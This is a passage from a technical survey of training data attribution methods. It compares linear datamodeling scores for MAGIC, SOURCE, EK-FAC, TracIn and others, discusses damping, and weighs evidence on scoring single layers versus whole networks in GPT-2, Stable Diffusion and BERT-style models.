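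These figures aren't comparable with the half-data results, because Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the initial weights and the order of the data. An excluded example gets a weight of zero and everything else stays the same, so there is no seed noise to limit the correlation. They call this single-model attribution, because it concerns what a particular training run would have produced. The other methods estimate the average over seeds, which puts them at a disadvantage here, especially when the removals are small. Averaging MAGIC over several seeds would predict average behaviour too, but would take several times as much compute.

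MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation per query as training the model. Fifty queries would take the computation of 150 to 250 training runs, more than many LDS tests need for their retrained models. MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training procedures aren't smooth and that finding a smooth variant can take work.

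The settings differ so much that the figures below don't form a ranking:

| Method | Model | Parameters behind the scores | Retraining test | LDS | Computation for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOURCE | GPT-2 | MLP and attention matrices | 100 half-size subsets, 5 seeds | Above EK-FAC and TracIn | About 6 times EK-FAC |
| FactGraSS | GPT-2 | Linear layers | 50 half-size subsets | 0.24 | One gradient per example, plus compression |
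| AirRep | Qwen2.5-0.5B | None (separate text encoder) | 100 random subsets | 0.26 | 10,000 short fine-tuning runs in advance |
| MAGIC | Gemma-2B | LoRA adapters | 1% removed, fixed seed | 0.97 | 3 to 5 training runs per query |

MAGIC's result shows that one fixed score per example can predict the effects of small removals almost perfectly, at least in smooth training. Methods that use less compute therefore score low in the same test because they estimate those effects poorly, or estimate the average over seeds instead, and not because the effects are inherently unpredictable.

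For the Gemma model, full and partial retraining are the same because only the adapters were trainable. Running MAGIC on a network with every layer trainable would be more useful for judging layer restriction. Researchers could compare its scores with restricted and all-layer EK-FAC scores for the same training run, without the noise of leave-one-out retraining.

### Curvature and damping

Better curvature estimates can raise the LDS. In the small digit networks of Hong and colleagues, replacing exact curvature with K-FAC lowered it overall. Compression causes a related loss. Hu and colleagues point out that projecting the curvature matrix before inverting it leaves out any movement of the weights outside the projected subspace. Restricting layers causes the same problem, because inverting a block of the matrix differs from taking a block of its inverse. Reducing this loss may explain some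 of the improvement when LoGRA keeps more numbers per layer, although the larger projection also preserves more of the gradients themselves.

The damping $\lambda$ is harder to set. SOURCE gives one interpretation of what it does. Suppose a segment of training has $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$. Along a direction with curvature $\sigma$, SOURCE multiplies the example's gradient by

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}$$

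Along a direction with curvature $\sigma$, an undamped influence function multiplies the gradient by $1/\sigma$ and a damped one by $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$. Bae and colleagues show that the SOURCE factor behaves much like the damped one with $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $K$ is the number of training steps. If $\eta K$ is 100, $\lambda$ is 0.01. In a sharply curved direction with $\sigma = 1$, all three factors are close to 1. In a flat direction with $\sigma = 0.001$, the undamped factor is 1,000, while SOURCE gives 95 and the damped formula gives 91. The SOURCE factor is smaller than the undamped one because training hasn't had time to move the weights very far in a flat direction. On this reading, the right damping depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so no single value suits every model.

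Researchers choose the damping term in very different ways. Grosse and colleagues set it to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue for each weight matrix. Bae and colleagues set it to $10^{-8}$ for the influence functions they compared with SOURCE, to be consistent with TRAK. Some of SOURCE's advantage over influence functions could therefore come from this choice of damping.

Hu and colleagues warn that damping needs careful attention. For each combination of model, dataset and compression method, they tried ten damping values from $10^{-7}$ to 100, kept the one with the highest LDS on 10% of the test queries, and reported results on the other 90%. This is a fair way to compare compression methods, but it requires retrained models, which people usually don't have when they use attribution on a large model. Without retrained models, they may choose a worse damping value and get less accurate scores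 than the published figures suggest.

The Bayesian influence function has a similar setting, which controls how strongly it pulls its samples toward the trained weights. Kreer and colleagues report that the method's LDS is stable across a wide range of values of this setting.

Damping can also distort a comparison between restricted and all-layer scores. A value that suits the last layer may be far too large or too small for the whole network, whose curvature can be on a different scale. Each score should have its own damping value, chosen using queries, and preferably retrained models, that are not used in the final test.

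### When the effects of examples don't add up

The LDS tests sums of fixed scores, so it can't give credit for anything that a sum can't express. Heidari and colleagues give an example with four groups of training data. Groups 1 and 2 both contain one necessary fact, and groups 3 and 4 both contain another. The model answers the query correctly if it has at least one group from each pair:

$$v(S) = \big[1-(1-z_1)(1-z_2)\big]\,\big[1-(1-z_3)(1-z_4)\big]$$

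Here $z_i$ is 1 if group $i$ is in the training set and 0 otherwise. There are six ways to choose half of the groups. Training on {1, 2} or {3, 4} gives 0, and the other four subsets give 1.

No fixed scores can predict this. The six subsets form three pairs, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, {1, 3} and {2, 4}, and {1, 4} and {2, 3}, and the two sums in each pair add up to the total of all four scores. So if one subset in a pair ranks first, the other ranks last, and if one ranks second, the other ranks second from last. The two failing subsets therefore have the same average rank as the four successful ones, and the LDS is exactly 0 for any scores that don't give all six subsets the same sum. Leave-one-out retraining wouldn't help either, because removing any one group from the full data changes nothing.

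A low LDS can thus reflect redundancy in the data rather than a bad attribution method. How often this happens on real data is less clear. Heidari and colleagues propose datamodels that allow for such interactions. On an artificial reasoning task designed to have strong interactions, their best model cut prediction error by 89% compared with a linear datamodel. The improvement was much smaller when they fine-tuned a model on factual associations. The share of variance explained rose from 0.579 to 0.668, so the linear datamodel already captured most of what the more flexible one could predict.

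AirRep also departs from simple addition by giving more weight to the examples in a subset most closely related to the query. Without this weighting, its average LDS was 0.20 instead of 0.26. But when Sun and colleagues added similar weighting to LoGRA, its LDS improved only marginally. LoGRA's low LDS in that experiment therefore probably comes mainly from errors in its scores for individual examples.

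### Single documents and large models

Most attribution questions concern one document or a few, while the LDS tests large random groups. If effects do add up, the two are closely related. Write $t_i$ for the true contribution of example $i$. Over all subsets of a given size, the Pearson correlation between the summed scores and the summed contributions is exactly

$$\frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)(t_i - \bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2 \sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

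This is the correlation between scores and contributions across individual examples. The Spearman version is close to this correlation when the groups are large. Subset retraining can therefore measure how well the scores match individual contributions on average, with far less noise than leave-one-out retraining.

An average over thousands of examples can still hide a serious mistake about one of them. Suppose 10,000 documents have contributions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one more document has a contribution of 20. If a method scores all the ordinary documents perfectly but gives this one a 0, its scores still have a correlation of 0.98 with the true contributions. A last-layer score could fail this way on the only document that mentions a rare name, and its LDS would barely fall.

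Removing the top-scoring examples and retraining is a more direct test than the LDS of whether a method finds the important ones, and the two tests can disagree. On CIFAR-10, SOURCE didn't have the highest LDS when Bae and colleagues averaged scores over several models. But when they removed the highest-scoring training images for each test image and retrained, SOURCE was better than the other methods at finding images whose removal changed the prediction.

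The LDS also doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. A method can rank the effects correctly without showing whether removing a document would make a noticeable difference. Ilyas and Engstrom found that the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC weren't of the right order of magnitude, so they had to rescale them to plot them beside the real losses. MAGIC's predictions needed no rescaling.

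The LDS requires $M \times R$ training runs, which restricts it to small models or short fine-tuning runs. Sun and colleagues used it with models of up to 7 billion parameters by fine-tuning an existing model on each subset. All the language-model experiments in this section also start from pretrained weights, which stay the same whichever examples are removed, so they test attribution to the fine-tuning data only. If the model learned a fact during pretraining, these experiments can't show whether a score would find the document it came from.

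## Linear datamodeling scores of single layers and of weighted layers

Retraining takes most of the compute needed for a linear datamodeling score (LDS). Once the models are retrained, an experimenter can test scores from any set of layers against them without further training. Li and colleagues did this for an image generator, one small group of parameters at a time, and then learned how much each group should count. Their study is the most direct evidence on whether a score needs all the layers. They give the LDS in percent, so a value of 22.72 is a rank correlation of 0.2272.

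### One group of weights at a time

The image generator was Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps. A U-Net predicts the noise. Its "down" blocks shrink the image to a coarse representation, a middle block processes that, and its "up" blocks bring it back to full size. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the U-Net on ArtBench-2, a set of 5,000 post-impressionist and ukiyo-e artworks, using LoRA with 25.5 million trained adapter weights.

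The scores come from D-TRAK, a variant of TRAK introduced in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2023). D-TRAK takes gradients of the average squared size of the predicted noise instead of the training loss. This change raises the linear datamodeling score (LDS), though Zheng and colleagues call their results counter-intuitive.

Li and colleagues split the adapter weights into 128 consecutive groups by position in the U-Net and calculated an LDS for each group using only that group's gradients. The U-Net has 128 attention projections, so each group is probably the adapter on a single weight matrix, with about 200,000 weights on average.

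Some groups had a high LDS, while others, especially in the shallower blocks, contributed very little. The groups in two of the up blocks scored especially high, with an average LDS of 5.58. The output projections of the attention layers scored higher than the query, key and value projections of the cross-attention layers, which connect the image to the text prompt.

With all the groups, D-TRAK had an LDS of 22.72 ± 1.02 on ArtBench-2. This figure and the single-group figure come from matching settings, as far as the paper describes them: the same fine-tuning set-up, the same attribution method, 64 half-size subsets and 1,000 generated images as queries. Using only an average group from the best blocks therefore gives about a quarter of the all-layer LDS, with under 1% of the weights.

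The 5.58 is an average over groups scored separately, so it doesn't show how a whole block would score. The combined score could be much higher. If each group is one projection, the two best blocks contain 48 groups. In the earlier signal-and-noise model, about 18 equally good groups with independent errors would match the all-layer score, and all 48 would reach about 36. The real all-layer score of 22.72 is well below that. Either the groups share many of their errors, or weak groups elsewhere lower the total, or seed noise in the retrained models limits how high any score can get. If the two blocks together had an LDS above 22.72 on the same retrained models, leaving out the other layers would improve the score.

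Li and colleagues argue that the pattern across groups is a stable property of the model. They compared the lists of 128 LDS values across three datasets and two attribution methods and found an average cosine similarity of 0.689. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because lists of mostly positive numbers tend to have a high cosine similarity even when they are unrelated. Two lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75.

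### Learning the weights

Instead of choosing layers, Li and colleagues multiply each layer's contribution by a weight. With $q$ for the query gradient, $r$ for the training gradient and $H$ for the curvature matrix, the weighted score is

$$\tilde s = q^\top W H^{-1} r = \sum_j w_j\, q_j^\top \left(H^{-1} r\right)_j$$

$W$ is a diagonal matrix that repeats the weight $w_j$ for every entry of group $j$. For TracIn, $H$ is the identity matrix.

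The weights apply only to the query gradient so that the vector $H^{-1}r$, which doesn't depend on the query, needs to be computed only once per training example. Weighting the training gradients as well would mean recomputing this vector for every training example each time the weights changed. With weights only on the query side, each layer's contribution to a score is one stored number, and trying new weights takes only a new weighted sum.

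Giving a layer a weight of zero is therefore not always the same as leaving it out. In the earlier network with two weights, giving layer 2 a weight of zero for the query with gradient (1, 0) leaves the scores at 0.667 for example $a$ and 0.70 for example $c$, because the full inverse has already accounted for the effect of $c$ through layer 2. Leaving layer 2 out before inverting gives 0.50 and 0.30, which reverses the ranking. The two operations agree only when the method ignores the coupling between layers, as TracIn and EK-FAC do. If a method inverts one matrix for all the layers, a low weight on a layer doesn't mean that its training gradients are unnecessary.

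To learn the weights without retraining, Li and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\,\frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in \text{top-}k}\tilde s_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \tilde s_i^2}}$$

averaged over many queries. The numerator is the average score of the $k$ training examples that currently rank highest, and the ranking is updated at every step. The denominator is the overall size of the scores. The reasoning is that most training examples hardly affect a given query, so the overall size mostly measures noise, while the top scores contain the signal. A softmax keeps the weights positive and makes them sum to one. Once the per-layer scores are stored, learning the weights typically takes less than a minute.

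Suppose there are 100 training examples and $k$ is 1. Layers A and B each give one example a score of 1. Layer A gives the other 99 a score of 0.1 each, so its ratio is 0.71, while layer B gives them 0.3 each, so its ratio is 0.32. The method will favour layer A. This is right if A's top example matters to the query, but the ratio would be the same if removing that example changed nothing. The objective rewards scores that stand out, and only retraining can show whether the examples with those scores matter to the query.

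### Results with learned weights

For the language-model test, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2-small from scratch on WikiText-103, cut into 232,585 sequences of 512 tokens. They also retrained it from scratch on each of 100 random halves of the data. They learned the layer weights on 523 sequences and measured the LDS on 487 others.

They also trained two image classifiers, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), on 50,000 ImageNet photos. The table gives the LDS in percent with 95% intervals.

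| Model | Method | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | TracIn | 6.31 ± 0.88 | 9.23 ± 0.96 |
| GPT-2-small | TRAK | 12.69 ± 1.00 | 14.63 ± 1.04 |
| GPT-2-small | LoGRA | 11.42 ± 1.00 | 12.86 ± 1.04 |
| GPT-2-small | EK-FAC | 15.14 ± 1.04 | 18.33 ± 1.13 |
| ResNet-18 | TracIn | 11.39 ± 1.06 | 23.92 ± 1.26 |
| ResNet-18 | TRAK | 16.86 ± 1.03 | 23.30 ± 1.18 |
| ViT-B/16 | TracIn | 9.67 ± 0.94 | 17.63 ± 1.08 |
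| ViT-B/16 | TRAK | 14.77 ± 0.97 | 16.74 ± 1.03 |

TracIn here uses only the final checkpoint, so it is just a product of gradients. The EK-FAC version combines LoGRA's projected gradients with EK-FAC curvature.

Every score improved, by 13% to 46% on GPT-2. The intervals for LoGRA overlap, and those for TRAK on GPT-2 just touch, but both versions of a score are compared with the same retrained models, which cancels much of the error in their difference. However, if the intervals were computed as though the 487 queries were independent, they are too narrow.

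The equally weighted GPT-2 scores are probably layer-restricted too. Li and colleagues used LoGRA with projections of rank 96, and it stores 442,368 numbers per sequence, which equals 48 × 96². GPT-2-small has 48 linear weight matrices across its 12 blocks, with two for attention and two for the MLP in each block. The scores therefore seem to cover all of these matrices but not the embeddings, which also changed during retraining.

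The paper plots learned weights only for the U-Net and doesn't show which GPT-2 matrices got the largest weights. The language-model result is therefore evidence that some unequal weighting predicts retraining better than an equal one, but it doesn't support choosing any particular layers, such as MLP layers or middle layers.

For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Li and colleagues took one extra training step on each query's top-ranked example, instead of retraining, and measured how much more likely the query became. Weighting improved this result from 1.78% to 1.92% for LoGRA and from 0.04% to 0.65% for TracIn. Adding a step at the end of training can give different results from removing a document at the start. On GPT-2, for example, EK-FAC had the highest LDS, but TRAK did best on a version of this test with 128 top-ranked examples.

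The gains in image generation were smaller for the methods that already scored well. On ArtBench-2, learned weights raised TracIn's score from 17.63 to 22.02 and D-TRAK's from 22.72 to 25.15. The best method in the comparison, the Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS), improved only from 30.47 to 31.58.

Some of what the weights capture seems to be a property of the model. Weights learned on Naruto, a set of 1,221 anime images, improved all five methods on ArtBench-2, and ArtBench-2 weights improved all five on Naruto. These results are better evidence of a stable pattern than the cosine similarities. Weights transferred less well between methods. Three of the four sets of weights learned with other methods made DAS worse, in one case lowering its score from 30.47 to 28.69. A good weight for a layer therefore depends on both the layer and the errors the method makes there.

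The best weights may also depend on what someone wants to trace. Li and colleagues learned separate weights for the subject, style and background of synthetic images. In the validation test, subject weights raised the share of the ten top-ranked images with the right subject from 19.4% to 50.6%, but cut the share with the right style from 61.8% to 30.6%. These shares measure resemblance, not the effect of removing an image, but they suggest that one choice of layers may not suit every query.

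### Reweighting and deletion

Li and colleagues' results show that equal weighting isn't optimal, but they don't establish whether any layer can be removed. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so even the lowest-ranked layer still contributes. One could test removal by setting the smallest weights to zero and recalculating the LDS.

One of their ablations comes closer to deletion, though they ran it for another reason. They removed the denominator from the objective, leaving only the average of the top scores. Because the weights must sum to one, that average is highest when all the weight is on the group with the largest top scores. On ArtBench-2, the LDS fell well below the equally weighted value for every method, from 22.72 to 14.69 for D-TRAK, from 17.63 to 6.89 for TracIn, and from 30.47 to 7.72 for DAS. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the denominator is necessary. If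 the weights did concentrate on a few groups, the drop is also evidence against choosing layers by the size of their scores.

### Other explanations for the differences between layers

Reweighting can raise the LDS even if no layer is more informative than another. Gradients can be much larger in one layer than in another for reasons unrelated to influence, and TracIn adds them up without rescaling, so weights that only evened out these sizes would raise its LDS. This may explain why weighted TracIn caught up with weighted TRAK on both image classifiers, because one weight per layer could make much of the same correction as TRAK's curvature matrix. EK-FAC already rescales each layer by its own curvature, so its gain on GPT-2 is less likely to come from evening out gradient sizes.

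But damping could explain part of that gain. For each method except TracIn, Li and colleagues tried five damping values between 0.005 and 50, and they don't mention using separate values for separate layers. Suppose one layer has a curvature of 1, another has 0.01, and the damping is 0.1. The damped formula multiplies the first layer's gradient by 0.91 instead of 1, and the second layer's by 9.1 instead of 100. This makes the second layer's term ten times too small relative to the first's, which a weight ten times as large would correct. That weight could be mistaken for a sign that the layer is important, even though a separate damping value for each layer might have made the same correction.

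Damping chosen for the whole network may also have lowered the single-group scores, in which case 5.58 is an underestimate.

Another concern is that Li and colleagues learn the weights from the same rankings they want to improve. If all the layers wrongly rank long documents near the top, those documents will be among the top $k$, and the learned weights could reinforce the error. Their robustness test, which added random noise to the per-layer scores while learning the weights, addresses this only partly. For TracIn on the vision transformer, the results barely changed until the noise was more than ten times the scores' standard deviation. But independent noise averages out over many examples and queries, unlike an error shared by all the layers.

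The rise in LDS is the best answer to this objection. The LDS is not part of the objective, and it improved in all the main comparisons, so learning from flawed rankings still brought the scores closer to retraining. The choice of $k$ leaves some doubt about the size of the improvement. Li and colleagues tried ten values of $k$ and ten strengths of a penalty on the weights, and reported results for the best $k$. On SB-Pokemon, a set of 600 synthetic images, the best $k$ raised TracIn's LDS from 9.34 to 11.79, but a $k$ of 100 lowered it to 6.23. If they picked the best $k$ by its LDS on the evaluation queries, the reported gains are somewhat too high. Someone working with a large model would have no retrained models for choosing $k$, and a bad choice can be worse than equal weights.

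Size is the most obvious confound in the single-group results. One group has far fewer weights than the whole network, so its low LDS might have little to do with where those weights are. Compression may add to the size confound. Li and colleagues reduced each example's gradient to 25,472 numbers in the diffusion experiments, exactly 199 for each of 128 groups, so a single-group score may be based on only 199 numbers.

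The random masks of Hu and colleagues help to separate the effect of how many weights are used from the effect of where they are. On a ResNet-9 with 4.83 million weights, TRAK had an LDS of 36.9% when they kept the gradients of 2,048 weights chosen at random from the whole network, and 41.6% when they projected all the gradients down to 2,048 numbers. So using 0.04% of the weights, scattered across the network, can work nearly as well as projecting all the gradients, though masks did far worse than projection on the music transformer. A fair test of a single layer would compare it with a random mask of the same size over all the layers of the same model. If the mask did better, the layer's lower score would come from restricting the weights to one place, not from their number.

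### Other comparisons between parts of a network

*Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024), by Lin, Tao and colleagues, introduced DAS and also tested a layer restriction. They trained a small diffusion model on CIFAR-2, 5,000 images from two CIFAR-10 classes, and computed DAS from the U-Net's up-block alone. They chose the up-block because earlier work had found it important for generating images, so the LDS was a real test of that choice. They describe the LDS as competitive with the full model's. This fits the high values Li and colleagues found in the up blocks of Stable Diffusion, and suggests that a larger, well-chosen part of a network can keep most of the signal.

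Schioppa's *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) compares single layers of a language model with the whole network, but without retraining. For each of 4,096 pairs of examples, Schioppa calculated the product of the two examples' gradients in GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-103, once with all the weights and once with a single layer, and then correlated the two sets of products. The correlation was 0.16 for the token embeddings and 0.75, 0.89, 0.90, 0.89, 0.78 and 0.38 for the six transformer layers listed. Randomly compressing the full gradient to 8,192 numbers gave a correlation of 0.98.

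Layer selection certainly changes influence scores, but Schioppa's conclusion that it distorts them treats the full-gradient score as the truth. In Li and colleagues' test on GPT-2, a full-gradient score had an LDS of only 6.31%. If a score correlates at 0.06 with the true effects, a second score that correlates with it at 0.90 could correlate with the true effects at anything from about −0.38 to 0.49, much worse or much better than the first. Large layers also dominate an unweighted sum over layers, so a layer's high correlation with the full-gradient score partly reflects its size. Schioppa acknowledges that agreement with full gradients may not be the definitive measure, and decided against the LDS because it would have required fine-tuning at least 50 models.

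The available comparisons are these, with the LDS in percent:

| Study | Model and method | Part scored | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Stable Diffusion adapters, D-TRAK | One of 128 groups, average in the two best blocks | 5.58 | 22.72 for all groups |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-2-small, EK-FAC | Linear layers with learned weights | 18.33 | 15.14 with equal weights |
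| Lin and colleagues | Small diffusion model, DAS | Up-block only | "Competitive" | Full model |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-2-small, influence function | 4,096 random weights in each linear layer | 23.9 | 23.4 for LoGRA at the same size |
| Schioppa | GPT-2, product of gradients | One layer | No LDS; correlation of 0.16 to 0.90 | Full-gradient score |

Scores are mainly comparable within a row, because the same method can score differently in different experiments. For example, DAS had an LDS of 30.68 for generated CIFAR-2 images in one of Lin and colleagues' settings and 12.66 in Li and colleagues' experiment.

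For language models, the missing result is an LDS comparison, on the same retrained models, between an all-layer score and a last-layer, MLP-only, attention-only or embeddings-only score. Neither Li and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues report one, although it would now take little extra work. Li and colleagues already have 100 retrained GPT-2 models and a separate score for each group of weights, and with EK-FAC, an MLP-only score is just the sum over the MLP matrices. The answer would probably hold for other subset sizes, since Bae and colleagues found that the ranking of attribution methods typically stays the same as the share of removed data changes. Embeddings would take more work because EK-FAC doesn't cover them.

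Vitel and Chhabra filtered training data using scores from different layers, and *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) used such scores to select fine-tuning data for LLaMA-2-7B. Both judged a layer by how well the model performed after training on the chosen data, rather than by how well the layer's scores predicted the change in the model's output for a particular query.

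## Deleting or filtering data by layer-restricted scores, then retraining

The argument about which layers to use relies mostly on experiments that remove training data according to its attribution scores, rather than at random as in a test with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The experimenter ranks the training examples by a layer-restricted score, deletes those at one end of the ranking, retrains, and measures how the model has changed. The experimenter prefers the layer whose scores lead to the larger change in the expected direction.

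The debate began with Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, who measured the effect on single predictions. For one test example, they call training examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. Let $p(\theta)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the test example's correct class, and let $\theta_{+k}$ be the weights after training without the top $k$ proponents. The deletion result is

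$$\mathrm{DEL}_+(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[p(\theta_{+k}) - p(\theta)\big]$$

where the average is over repeated training runs. It should be negative, and the corresponding result for opponents should be positive. Averaging over several values of $k$ gives one number for each. Because the design removes many examples and averages over runs, the effects are much easier to measure than in leave-one-out retraining.

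A drawback of this test is that its result depends only on which examples are at the end of the ranking. Suppose 10,000 training examples have additive, normally distributed effects. A score that gives 1 to the 100 most helpful examples and 0 to all the others would get the best possible result for $k = 100$, yet its correlation with the true effects would be only 0.27.

### The cancellation effect

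Yeh and colleagues wanted to know whether the usual restriction to the last layer was a good choice. They suspected that it suffered from the cancellation effect, in which large per-example gradients sum to a small net change. For a group of weights $W$ they measure this with the ratio

$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_c \sum_i \eta_c\, \|\nabla_W L(z_i, W_c)\|}{\sum_c \|W_{c+1} - W_c\|}$$

where $c$ runs over saved checkpoints, $i$ over training examples, and $\eta_c$ is the learning rate. The numerator adds up the sizes of the gradients, and the denominator adds up how far the weights moved. If three examples have gradients of 3, −3 and 1 on a weight, the sizes sum to 7 but the net push is 1, so for a single training step the ratio is 7. If only one example touches a weight, the ratio is 1. Yeh and colleagues argue that weights with a high ratio do little to shape the model but still add large terms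 to the scores, which makes it harder to tell important examples from unimportant ones.

They first tested biases, the constants a network adds to its neurons' inputs, in a small convolutional network trained to sort AG News articles into four topics. Its 102 biases had a ratio of 16,789, compared with 2,555 for the other weights. The summed gradients of the two groups were similar in size, but the biases moved only about a sixth as far. Leaving the biases out of TracIn roughly doubled the effect of deleting proponents, from −0.036 to −0.065, and raised the effect of deleting opponents from 0.011 to 0.046. The biases therefore seem to have added more noise than signal.

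They then scored each layer of the same network separately, without the biases:

| Weights scored | Cancellation ratio | Change after deleting proponents | Change after deleting opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer (word embeddings) | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second layer | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third layer | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last layer | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All layers | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

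This is a rare direct comparison between restricted and all-layer scores on retrained models. Scores from the embeddings alone did about as well as scores from all layers, while scores from the last layer alone did much worse. Deleting the opponents identified by last-layer scores even lowered the probability of the correct class.

The table is weaker evidence for cancellation as the cause. It covers only four layers, and the all-layer score beat the second layer on opponents despite a higher ratio. Also, the embeddings have 3.2 million weights and the last layer has 440, so some of the last layer's deficit may come from having so few weights, as with the single groups in the LDS experiments on Stable Diffusion.

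In theory, too, cancellation can't by itself mean that a layer is uninformative. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero in every layer (apart from any weight decay), and the influence function is derived for this state. In the example with gradients of 3, −3 and 1, deleting the first example changes the net push from 1 to −2, because the first was cancelling the second. The ratio describes how far a weight moved during training, but a deletion test depends on how far it would have moved on different data.

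### Scores from word embeddings

For transformers, Yeh and colleagues proposed TracIn-WE, which applies TracIn to the word embeddings alone. The dot product then reduces to a sum over the words that the training example $z$ and the test example $z'$ share:

$$\text{TracIn-WE}(z,z') = \sum_{w \in z \cap z'} \nabla_w L(z)^\top\, \nabla_w L(z')$$

BERT-base has 23 million embedding weights, but two texts usually share so few words that the sum takes little computation. A shorter variant keeps only the ten word positions with the largest gradients in each text.

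The score depends on context as well as on shared words, because the gradients pass back through all the higher layers. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with the word "not" in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The word's gradients had a similarity of 0.34 between two examples that had the same label and used it for plain negation. The similarity was −0.05 when the second example used it in the phrase "not only". Texts with no ordinary words in common can still get a nonzero score, because BERT adds the same markers to the start and end of every input.

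The main experiments used three text-classification tasks: toxic comments, AG News, and MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. Yeh and colleagues deleted 10 to 100 of 50,000 training examples for each of 40 test examples on toxic comments and 100 on AG News. On MNLI, they deleted 20 to 5,000 training examples for each of 30 test examples. They retrained ten times for every setting, which took 19,800 fine-tuning runs on MNLI alone. Each cell below gives the change after deleting proponents, followed by the change after deleting opponents.

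| Task and model | Last-layer TracIn | Word-count baseline | TracIn-WE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, BERT-small | −0.013, +0.023 | −0.067, +0.063 | −0.100, +0.149 |
| AG News, BERT-small | −0.021, +0.028 | −0.090, +0.072 | −0.166, +0.130 |
| MNLI, BERT-base | +0.006, +0.026 | −0.004, +0.005 | −0.198, +0.169 (ten positions) |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | +0.001, +0.003 | −0.001, +0.006 | −0.030, +0.033 |

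On BERT, TracIn-WE's advantage over the last layer is far too large to be noise. Last-layer influence functions did no better overall than last-layer TracIn on the two smaller tasks. On RoBERTa, Yeh and colleagues say TracIn-WE is still significantly better, but their standard deviations are around 0.02. TracIn-WE's lead over last-layer TracIn is about 1.5 standard deviations for proponents and one for opponents, which is only suggestive.

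The word-count baseline multiplies TF-IDF similarity by the product of the two examples' loss gradients at the model's output. With the BERT models, it beat every last-layer score on toxic comments and AG News, so much of the benefit there may come from matching words. On MNLI, where one negation can reverse the label, the baseline had almost no effect, while TracIn-WE had its largest effect. The MNLI result is better evidence that embedding gradients contain information from the higher layers.

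The last layer's weakness also has a simpler explanation than cancellation. A last-layer TracIn score is the similarity of the training and test texts' final activations, multiplied by the product of their loss gradients at the output. If most texts have similar activations, the ranking mainly reflects how badly the model fits each training example, regardless of the test example. Yeh and colleagues found that different test examples often shared top proponents. Such a score may identify examples that are difficult in general, but not which of them matter to a particular prediction.

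A layer can yield good scores even when the training data don't change it, so a good score doesn't necessarily show where influence passes through the network. Another experiment tested TracIn-WE on texts with little overlap by ranking only the 5,000 toxic-comment training examples that shared the fewest words with the test example. The embeddings were frozen during training. Deleting the proponents chosen by TracIn-WE changed the prediction by −0.018, and deleting the opponents changed it by +0.026, compared with −0.006 and +0.010 for last-layer TracIn. Retraining only the embeddings would have had no effect, because they were frozen. Their gradients were still useful for scoring because they summarized how the higher layers process each text.

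On the transformers, Yeh and colleagues compared TracIn-WE with last-layer scores but not with all-layer scores, so these results don't show that embeddings can adequately replace the whole network. Yeh and colleagues also limit their conclusion about the last layer to classifiers in which all layers are trained, and leave open whether it holds for generated text or when only the last layer is fine-tuned.

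### Filtering mislabelled examples

Vitel and Chhabra challenged both the preference for embeddings and the cancellation argument, using larger models and a different test. They flipped 20% of the training labels in eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark, each with up to 4,500 training examples. After fine-tuning a model on the noisy data, they scored every training example by its average influence on 500 validation examples. They then removed the lowest-scoring 30%, fine-tuned again from the original starting point, and recorded the best test accuracy. They repeated each configuration with ten random seeds.

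Vitel and Chhabra used three types of score: TracIn at a single checkpoint, the cosine between training and validation gradients, and DataInf, which adds an approximate curvature correction. Fine-tuning changed only the classification head and LoRA adapters on the attention layers. They also computed gradients for the embeddings, although these stayed frozen.

They compared configurations in pairs on the same task and seed. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that a configuration won. With scores averaged in the ordinary way, the best configurations were:

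| Model | Attention layers | Best configurations |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 24 | DataInf on layers 18–23 (win rate 0.70), then cosine on 12–17 (0.56) and TracIn on embeddings (0.51) |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 16 | DataInf on layers 4–7 (0.64), level with random removal (0.64) |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 28 | Cosine on layers 7–13, DataInf on layers 0–6 and 7–13 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | DataInf on layers 8–15 (0.71) and 0–7 (0.69), TracIn on layers 0–7 |

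Vitel and Chhabra conclude that middle attention layers are better than embeddings. The table supports early-to-middle layers for the three newer models, but the best layers of RoBERTa-Large are in its last quarter. The choice of score matters as well. In their separate ranking for TracIn, at least one embedding-based version is in first place on all four models, sometimes tied with an attention group. So the method that Yeh and colleagues recommended still works well here, and the case against embeddings rests mostly on DataInf and cosine scores. (DataInf takes too much computation to run on the embeddings at all.)

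The classification head, the last layer, usually did worst. Vitel and Chhabra report that the best layers beat the worst by 10–15% on Mistral. Averaging their accuracies over the eight tasks gives smaller gaps within each type of score, at 5.0 percentage points for TracIn, 5.9 for DataInf and 8.6 for cosine. Even so, filtering by averaged head scores did worse than removing 30% of the data at random. Such filtering must be discarding many clean examples that the model needs.

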